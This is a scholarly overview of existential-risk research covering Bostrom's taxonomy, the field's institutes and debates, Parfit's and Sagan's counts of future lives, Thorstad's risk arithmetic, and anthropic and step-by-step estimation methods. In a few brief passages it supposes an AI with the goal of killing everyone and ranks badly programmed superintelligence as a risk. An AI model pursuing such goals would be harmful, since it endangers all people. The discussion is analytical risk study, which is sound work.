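Bostrom also argued that ordinary ways of managing risk would fail against existential risks. People learned to deal with poisonous food, car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics by suffering them many times and adjusting. He wrote that, for humanity as a whole, even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they did not settle its long-term fate. An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to adjust afterwards, so precautions have to come before the first one. He thought instinct and custom were poor guides too, because there had probably been no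 significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from the very rare impact of a large asteroid or comet. Protection is also a global public good. Every country benefits from it whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

Nobody could learn by trial and error from human extinction, but people can learn this way from some of the events that might lead to it. An ordinary epidemic tests vaccines and hospitals, and a false alarm tests the control of nuclear weapons. Experience can therefore improve some of the defences against extinction.

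Bostrom sorted the disasters into four classes:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity", a radically enhanced form of life.
- **Shrieks:** posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value.

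Bostrom then used his judgement to rank the possible bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, in the form of self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered pathogen. Asteroids and comets, the best-measured danger, were tenth, near the bottom of the list. He left out supervolcanoes because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity. His classes raised a different difficulty, because he defined crunches, shrieks and whimpers by reference to a posthuman future that many people do not want.

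### The institutes

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. The risk researcher Seth Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American organisation, in 2011. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In 2018 Hilary Greaves established the Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, to use philosophy and economics to study how to do the most good. Much of its work concerned the difficulties of influencing the distant future.

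Both Oxford institutes have closed. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024, according to the institute's closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024). The Oxford Times reported that Anders Sandberg, a former senior researcher at the institute, blamed "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". Both accounts come from the institute's side. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, though it expected other researchers to continue parts of its work.

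The Cambridge centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were still operating in 2026, and Baum (2026) wrote in July as the institute's executive director. The field has therefore lost two of its main institutions for philosophical work but kept its main centres for studying the risks themselves.

The field's literature remains small and concentrated in a few countries. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched the Scopus database for publications up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Output rose steeply from about 2010. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent of the recent literature, and authors in Africa for 1.1 per cent. The figures are rough because the search covered only work in English and missed the many reports and online essays not published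 in journals.

### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three "waves", which differ in what they count as a catastrophe and how they study it:

| Wave | What is at stake | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from about 2002 | Humanity's potential to reach a technologically advanced, posthuman future | Tracing each hazard from cause to catastrophe; abstract arguments such as the doomsday argument |
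| Longtermist, from about 2009 | The expected value of the future | Expected-value calculations; expert surveys; simple models; personal probability estimates |
| Systems-based, from about 2014 | Human survival and civilisation, with no single agreed definition | Studying how societies are vulnerable and how failures spread |

Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. This gave the early researchers a problem, because the technologies that might create a posthuman future were also the ones they feared most. They could not simply recommend giving up these technologies, so they looked for ways to develop them safely.

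The longtermist wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and it did not require commitment to a posthuman future. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has only a 10 per cent chance of ever falling. If the future is worth almost nothing under the regime but would recover fully without it, the takeover destroys about 90 per cent of the future's expected value. It is therefore an existential catastrophe on this definition, even if the regime later falls. On Bostrom's definition, it would not be one if the regime fell, because the loss would not be permanent.

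Effective altruists also changed how researchers chose their subjects. They asked how important a problem was, how much progress further work could make, and how many people were already working on it. By these criteria, a smaller risk could deserve more money than a larger one. Beard and Torres say that this reasoning led many effective altruists to work on artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics, which had received less attention than nuclear war or climate change.

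Systems-based researchers objected to studying hazards one at a time. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy, separated the hazard from a society's vulnerability and its exposure. In a volcanic super-eruption, the eruption is the hazard, the failure of agriculture is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight is the exposure that connects them. A fragile society might collapse after a shock that a sturdier one would survive, so researchers who list only the largest hazards can miss the danger. A group at the Cambridge centre similarly asked which vital system a threat would damage, how the damage would spread worldwide, and why people would fail to stop it.

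Some of these researchers also rejected the earlier focus on lost future value. The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann argued that an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to living people. That gave her a reason to study slow problems such as soil erosion and shortages of fresh water, which are likely to do great harm even if they never cause extinction. This broader approach is less precise, because researchers who use different thresholds for a catastrophe cannot easily compare their estimates.

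The scheme is a rough guide. Beard and Torres stress that the waves overlap and that many scholars have moved between them. Their examples of systems-based work include Torres's own. Sundaram and Mani use the same three waves but place Bostrom's work in the second.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, turned these differences into an open dispute when they argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that existing approaches were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. In the later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) acknowledge that not every publication drawing on this approach explicitly supports every part of it, but maintain that it shapes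 the most widely read ones.

They mainly object that the definitions build in these values. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom's definition would class this as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. The example does not refute the definition, because two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. It is a stronger objection to maxipok, which treats both outcomes simply as failures.

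Ord tried to avoid the problem by defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. He proposed that people first make the world safe and then decide together what to aim for, in a "long reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that this matters little for an asteroid strike, which would be a disaster on almost any view. It matters more for a choice such as slowing technological progress, which a transhumanist would see as a danger but someone else might consider a precaution.

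Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about methods, arguing that researchers who assess each hazard separately will miss how hazards combine. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet may not look like a global threat on its own. But if a nuclear war or solar storm stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would return quickly, on top of the first disaster. Cremer and Kemp also think that speculative dangers receive too much attention because it is easier to tell a complete story about them, and that numerical estimates can make personal judgements look objective.

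Cremer and Kemp's most serious warning is that research on catastrophes could help cause one. Bostrom has suggested that some future technologies might be controllable only through constant worldwide surveillance, and Cremer and Kemp fear that an authoritarian government would welcome this as an excuse to impose it. They cite a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where governments could use more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity and size of the disaster. This correlation does not support the assumption that emergency powers save lives, though it also does not show that they caused the deaths.

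Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how likely catastrophes are from the ethics of how bad they would be. They also want researchers to state their assumptions and want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge policy proposals. They argue that relying on a single contested moral view is dangerous when everyone bears the consequences, but they do not claim that an unpopular view must be false.

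Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication for fear of offending funders, though she did not know whether the fear was justified. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, responded by offering to help fund critical work. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, said that anyone who had predicted such a reaction did not speak for the organization. These responses are evidence against the suspicion of retaliation, but they do not address the argument about values.

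One commenter said that Cremer and Kemp's paper covered too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing it. The commenter also complained that it ignored existing arguments for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, an approach Cremer and Kemp considered no more practical than banning the dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp do offer evidence that bans can work: a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research on weather modification as a weapon. But one success does not show that a ban would hold where the commercial or military rewards were much larger.

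The same commenter also pointed out that future generations cannot take part in a democratic decision. This is a gap in the proposal, since present voters could benefit themselves at the expense of people not yet born. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to be cautious about global catastrophes because they might die in one. That gives voters a reason to prevent disasters in their own lifetimes, but not necessarily to pay for protection against later ones.

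Risk is easier to separate from ethics in some questions than in others. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without deciding how much future people matter. A citizens' assembly setting the budget for asteroid defence would have to decide this, because the value of preventing extinction depends partly on whether the loss includes everyone who would have lived afterwards.

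## How much would be lost in an existential catastrophe

If the loss includes everyone who would have lived afterwards, extinction is a different kind of disaster from one that kills nearly everyone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. With today's population of about eight billion, the near-total war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the total war would kill another 80 million. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore think the step from peace to near-total war is 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction. Parfit thought most people would agree that the first step is larger, but he believed that the second is "very much greater".

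His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, Parfit wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. The survivors of a near-total war could rebuild and live out the rest of the day. (If they never recovered, the near-total war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the gap between the two wars would be much smaller.)

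Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who think the mere sum of happiness matters little, and care more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would regret the lost achievements, because the greatest ones probably lie ahead. Parfit thought non-religious ethics, which few people had studied systematically before about 1960, had the most room to improve.

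### Counting future lives

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) had put a number on the loss a year earlier, in an article on nuclear winter. Some people had argued that the difference between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone was only a factor of ten. Sagan answered that anyone who insisted on measuring extinction in numbers should include the people who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, roughly the span of a successful species. With about five billion people alive at a time, this gives

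5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion lives,

a million times the toll of a war that kills 500 million. Sagan also listed losses that a head count leaves out, including culture, science and the significance of the lives of all our ancestors.

Later estimates use the same multiplication with other inputs. Ten billion lives a century for a billion years (ten million centuries) gives 10¹⁷ lives. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a more cautious 10¹⁶, because he assumed a population of one billion.

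His much larger figures also depend on assumptions about technology. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. He then supposed that future people could build computers that use most of a star's energy and perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. The 2013 paper extends the calculation to all of the universe that people could reach and all the time available.

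| Estimate | Main assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan, 1983 | Five billion people on Earth for ten million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 2013 | One billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Round figure | Ten billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁷ |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Biological humans settle the reachable universe | 10³² |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Simulated minds settle the reachable universe | 10⁵² |

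Bostrom gave the last two figures in years of life, which are converted here into lives of a century each. The step from 10¹⁷ to 10³² requires travel between galaxies. The step to 10⁵² also requires that a computer simulation of a brain would be conscious and could have a life as good as a human one, and nobody knows whether either is true. The figures in the table are estimates of how many lives the available space, time and energy could support, not forecasts of how many people will live.

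### What the count assumes about value

Estimating the size of the loss from the number of future lives requires assuming that future lives count as much as present ones, that creating happy lives is good, and that the future will contain more good than bad. Each of these assumptions has critics, and the effect on the estimate depends on which one they reject.

Someone who thinks future lives count for less might discount them by 1 per cent for each year of delay. A life that begins in 1,000 years then counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. If 100 million people are born every year, all future lives together count for 100 million ÷ 0.01, or 10 billion present lives, however long humanity lasts. Extinction would still be more than twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, but the astronomical figures would be irrelevant. But this view treats one death today as worse than 20,000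 deaths in a thousand years, merely because of the date. It is more reasonable to discount future lives because they may never exist, and an objection discussed below is based on that kind of discounting.

The premise about creating happy lives is the most contested. According to *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, many philosophers are attracted to the thought that one state of affairs can be better or worse for a person only if that person exists in both. On this view, people who are never conceived miss out on nothing. Someone who concludes that their absence is no loss can still count eight billion deaths, which would justify a good deal of spending, since the earlier asteroid calculation counted only a billion deaths and no future people. They can also share the concern of Parfit's second group for science, art and justice. Many who see no value in creating happy lives still think it bad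 to create miserable ones, which gives them a reason to prevent a permanent tyranny.

Parfit thought this reason for dismissing future people would also excuse policies that are clearly objectionable. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources. The policy changes when people have children and with whom, so after some generations the people alive are not those who would have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit was sure that such a policy is open to moral objection, and concluded that the objection cannot depend on harm to particular people. But simply adding up well-being leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives. He admitted that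 he had not found a theory that avoids both problems, so his comparison of the two wars rests partly on a question he left open.

The premise that the future will be good is partly a factual claim. If a vast future has a 60 per cent chance of being very good and a 40 per cent chance of being equally bad, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. A fifth of the value of 10¹⁷ lives is still enormous. At even odds the expected value is zero, and if a bad future is more likely than a good one, extinction would prevent more harm than good, leaving aside the harm to people now alive. Someone this pessimistic still has a reason to work on catastrophes that humanity would survive, because the character of the surviving civilisation matters even more to them.

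### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts these premises for the sake of argument but questions the arithmetic. An existential catastrophe can take away only the future humanity would otherwise have had. If humanity is in great danger now and the danger continues, that future is probably short even if humanity survives this century.

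Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The expected value of the future is equal to that of four centuries if existential risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

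Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century goes up by *f* × *r*. Survival secures this century's value, *v*, and the expected value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

If every century carries the same risk, the value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how large that risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50. Both are worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

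If a century is worth ten billion lives and the risk continues in later centuries, cutting this century's risk by 1 per cent of its level is still worth 100 million lives. But cutting it by one trillionth of its level is worth only a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad (2023) points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well be better. The same tiny cut would seem worth about 17,000 lives if this century's risk were one in six and surviving it guaranteed 10¹⁷ future lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* counts neglect of the continuing background risk among the errors that inflate such estimates.

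The result is even worse for pessimists if the action lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

When existential risk is high, more generous assumptions about the future raise the value of reducing it less than one might expect. Thorstad lets the value of each century grow with the square of its distance from the present, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 49,950 if it is 0.2 per cent. He also considers an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every century, this time with all centuries equal in value. At 20 per cent risk, that action is worth five ninths of a century.

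### Whether the danger will pass

The assumption that matters most is that the risk never falls. Suppose that it is *r* this century and *q* in every later one. Survival is now worth *v* + *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which equals *v*/*q*, so the gain becomes

*f* × *v* × *r*/*q*.

Thorstad cites Ord's estimates of one in six for total risk this century and one in 10,000 for natural risk. If later risk falls to that natural level, the ratio of this century's risk to later risk, *r*/*q*, is about 1,667. A 1 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth nearly 17 centuries instead of a hundredth of a century. In this case, a higher present risk strengthens the case for action, as most people would expect.

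Sagan called such a dangerous period the "time of perils". In his account, a civilisation that acquires powerful technology either learns to limit its use or destroys itself. Parfit similarly wrote in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), a part of the same book, that the next few centuries will be the most important in human history.

The length of the dangerous period matters as well as the risk that follows it, because people who survive this century must still survive the remaining dangerous ones. Thorstad's figures below give the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 per cent in each dangerous century.

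| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the astronomical estimates depend on a short dangerous period being followed by a very safe one. Thorstad doubts this is likely. Pessimists think the present is dangerous because people have invented new means of destruction, and future inventions may be even more destructive.

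Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord compares it to an adolescent who may acquire prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. A world government would represent at most 20 times as many people as a country with at least 5 per cent of the world's population, such as India or China. He infers that unity could make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to that country's leaders, whereas pessimists need risk to fall by a factor of a thousand or more. The comparison is loose, since risk need not fall in proportion to concern. For example, governments eradicated smallpox with a fairly modest joint effort, ending deaths from it. But nobody has described a similarly permanent solution to dangerous technology in general.

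Thorstad thinks the best argument for a fall in risk comes from economics. In a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so an ideally run society moves more and more of its workers and research into safety. Under a range of conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

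One weakness is that the dangers pessimists fear most, such as engineered pandemics, come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. Ord opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids because the same technology could direct one towards the Earth. And real governments may spend less on protection than the ideal society would, since each can leave the cost to the others.

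Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But on Ord's figures, removing every natural risk would lower this century's total existential risk only from about 16.67 to 16.66 per cent. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility, raised by Bostrom, that an advanced AI system might end the dangerous period by managing the remaining risks itself.

These replies show that nobody has made a good case for a large, early fall in risk, but they do not make a constant risk probable. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years, and such a confident prediction would need a great deal of evidence.

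### A shrinking population

Humanity could also survive and still fall far short of 10¹⁷ lives. The estimate in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* assumes a population of ten billion for 500 million years. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) question whether birth rates would sustain such a population. A population replaces itself only if women have about 2.05 children on average, and two thirds of people live in countries where the rate is lower. In the United States it was 1.66 in 2020. If the whole world converged on that rate and stayed there, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

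The total is small because each generation would be only 1.66/2.05, or 81 per cent, as large as the one before. The infinite sum 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … is only about 5.3 generations of the present size. The decline would also be quick by historical standards. Geruso and Spears project 20 million births in 2350, down from about 140 million in 2022. The exact fertility rate makes little difference, since at rates from 1.0 to 1.8 children per woman, between 14 and 23 per cent of all human births are still to come.

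Geruso and Spears worry that a population of a few million or a few hundred million might not sustain a complex economy and would be easier for a disaster to wipe out. They do not expect the decline itself to continue to extinction. They quote a forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance of below-replacement fertility until 2300, and note that no country has yet returned from low fertility to a lasting rate high enough to prevent decline. Geruso adds, in an overview of the published version, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, that no known mechanism would automatically bring birth rates back to two. That is a good reason not to assume a stable population. But very low fertility has been widespread for only a few generations, a short record for predicting the next ten generations, let alone the next million years.

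Low fertility would also reverse Parfit's ranking. If birth rates stayed below replacement after a war, the number of future births would depend on how many people survived it. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would then also prevent about 99 per cent of the remaining 30 billion births, so the step from peace to that war would again be 99 times as bad as the step from that war to extinction. Parfit's ranking therefore depends on survivors having enough children to repopulate the Earth. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) raise a related doubt in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, arguing that in standard population models preventing extinction has no unique advantage over other uses of money.

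### Small credences in a vast future

Someone who maximises expected value can accept much of this and still think the stakes enormous. Suppose a person is 99 per cent confident that risk will stay at one in six and gives a credence of 1 per cent to its falling to one in 10,000 after this century. The expected gain from cutting this century's risk is then

(0.99 × *f* × *v*) + (0.01 × 1,667 × *f* × *v*) ≈ 17.7 × *f* × *v*.

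Nearly all of the gain comes from the possibility that the person thinks improbable. Averaging the two levels of risk before applying the formula would be a mistake, because it would give a gain of only about 1.01 × *f* × *v*. Survival is worth far more in a safe world than in a dangerous one, and averaging the risks first ignores this difference.

The same reasoning applies to population. If we assign a credence of 1 in 1,000 to risk falling far enough for humanity to last as long as the Earth is habitable, and a credence of 1 in 10 to the population then staying near ten billion, this possibility alone contributes 10¹⁷ ÷ 10,000, or 10¹³, expected lives. That is more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. With Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives, a credence of one in 10³⁰ would still give 10²² expected lives.

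The reply works only if such small credences may carry this much weight, which many philosophers deny, and it ignores the cost of reducing the risk. The same reasoning also applies to bad futures. A credence of 1 in 10,000 in a future of 10¹⁷ miserable lives would cancel the 10¹³ expected good lives, if misery counts as much as happiness. Anyone who relies on remote possibilities of a vast future therefore needs a reason to think that good vast futures are more probable than bad ones, and neither physics nor population forecasts can provide one.

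## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened

Several of the calculations above used Ord's estimates of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes and a one in 10,000 chance from natural causes alone. Researchers can't get either figure by counting past cases, because humanity has never died out. They instead base their estimates on how long humans have already survived, the steps by which a disaster could unfold, and the judgement of people who have studied the dangers.

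### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

The first method uses only the length of time that humans have existed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assumed that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, μ, has stayed constant, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They then calculated which values of μ would have made our survival so far very unlikely.

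The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are nearly 200,000 years old. With a natural extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one in a million chance of lasting that long. With a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have a one in ten chance. The upper limits on the annual risk are lower if the record starts earlier, either with a fossil from Morocco whose age was determined more recently or with the first members of the genus *Homo*.

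| Survival record | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's figure for natural risk. But these are upper limits, and the true risk could be much lower. The one in ten in the middle column is the chance that we would have survived *if* the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high. A full estimate would also require judging how plausible such a risk was to begin with.

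Other evidence fits the limits. The highest fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates are about 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, so the annual risk of extinction would exceed the 1 in 87,000 limit if each one killed everybody. But people survived the most severe eruption of the last two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

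The method fails for any danger that has grown. Humanity's survival for two hundred thousand years without nuclear weapons is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war. However, the record still gives some guidance about natural dangers that modern life makes worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must think that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied that risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest limit.

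### Whether survivors can trust a clean record

Everyone who examines the human record belongs to a species that survived. This creates an observation selection effect, because people can observe only histories that left observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that tend to leave no observers.

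In a made-up example, 1,000 planets have intelligent life, and each has a 50 per cent chance of a certain catastrophe over some long period. The catastrophe wipes out all observers nine times out of ten. About 500 planets escape it, and about 50 of the other 500 still have observers afterwards. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers have had the catastrophe, so observers who counted cases on those planets would put its frequency at about 9 per cent instead of 50.

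Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the conclusion that the historical record is biased in this way. Thomas argues that survival is itself evidence of low risk, and that this offsets the effect of the filter. Suppose our planet is either dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance of the catastrophe, or safe, with a 5 per cent chance, and the two seem equally likely at first. We then find no trace of the catastrophe.

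| | Dangerous planet | Safe planet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that observers survive | 55% | 95.5% |
| Chance of a clean record, given that they survive | 91% | 99.5% |
| Chance of surviving with a clean record | 50% | 95% |

Using only the middle row would lower the probability of a dangerous planet from 50 per cent to just 48, because survivors nearly always have a clean record. But survival was also more likely on a safe planet. The third row, which is the product of the first two, accounts for this and lowers the probability to 50/(50 + 95), or 34 per cent. Taking the clean record at face value gives the same answer.

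One can resist this objection to the anthropic shadow by refusing to treat survival as evidence, because in a universe with many inhabited planets, some observers would survive whether such planets were dangerous or safe. The 2022 essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* explores this reply but says it requires a peculiar rule about which observers to count as relevantly like us. The objection looks stronger than the original argument.

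Someone who accepts the shadow can still accept the limits on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the time a species needs before it can study its own past. If this depends on a single chance development, such as the origin of language, the limits in the first row of the table loosen by less than a factor of two, however improbable the development. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species to reach science would have reached it quickly and would find a record about 1,000 years long. Our record is 200 times longer, which is evidence against a risk that high.

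The limits fail only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to appear, because every species that develops science would then have a long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they spread through Europe and western Asia.

### The doomsday argument

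The doomsday argument, which Leslie defended, is also based on our position as observers, but it is about the future. About 10¹¹ people have been born so far. Suppose the number who will ever be born is either 2 × 10¹¹, in which case we are halfway through, or 2 × 10¹⁴, and that the smaller total at first seems to have a probability of 1 per cent.

The argument asks each of us to reason as if we were equally likely to occupy any place in the order of births. The chance of occupying our actual place is then 1 in 2 × 10¹¹ if the total is small and 1 in 2 × 10¹⁴ if it is large, which is a thousand times less. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability of the smaller total becomes

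(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91.

If we had started at even odds, the probability would become 99.9 per cent. At the present rate of about 140 million births a year, the remaining 10¹¹ births would take roughly 700 years.

The main reply is that the calculation leaves out the evidence that we exist at all. A history with a thousand times as many people has a thousand times as many places for us to occupy. On this view, known as the self-indication assumption, our existence multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000. Learning our place in the order then divides them by 1,000, which returns the probability to 1 per cent.

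But the assumption has the awkward consequence that a person should be almost certain, before looking through a telescope, that the universe contains an enormous number of people, because such a universe has more people one could be. The reply to the anthropic shadow requires only the much weaker premise that a world where everyone has died contains nobody to ask the question, so one can reject the shadow and remain undecided about the doomsday argument.

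A related argument starts from importance instead of birth order. It seems very unlikely in advance that we are among the most important people who will ever live. But if the present looks like a turning point in history, as Parfit and Sagan thought, that may be a reason to expect few people after us. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) argues that this version avoids a crucial flaw in the original, but that we can still resist its conclusion.

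### Following the steps to a disaster

New technologies have no long record, so researchers often break a possible disaster into the steps that would lead to it. They estimate the probability of the first step, then the probability of each later step if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these gives the probability of that route to disaster, and adding the probabilities of the separate routes gives the total.

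Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the extinction risk from nuclear war by multiplying the probability of war by the probability that a war would cause extinction. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction through nuclear winter, the risk that year was at least 1/3 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the upper limit on natural extinction risk inferred from the survival record. However, Kennedy's figure is the impression of someone involved in the crisis and the 1 in 1,000 is only a supposition, so the result is no more reliable than these guesses.

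A model with too few steps can overstate the risk of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to respond in time.

Treating the steps that lead to a disaster as independent can make the estimate too low. Suppose that a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 10,000. But if the same event can disable both, so that the second fails in half the cases where the first does, the true figure is 1 in 200. Analysts can also overlook a route to disaster altogether, which leaves its probability out of the total however carefully they estimate the others.

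The steps may be hard to define, too. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* divides extinction by artificial intelligence into three steps: people build human-level AI by 2100, it has the goal of killing everyone, and it succeeds. But some early systems might have that goal and be too weak to do much harm. If the second step instead refers to the first AI *capable* of killing everyone, the third step is certain by definition. So two people may give different probabilities for a step because they interpret it differently.

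### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation can also be careful, detailed and mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

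where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose that the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

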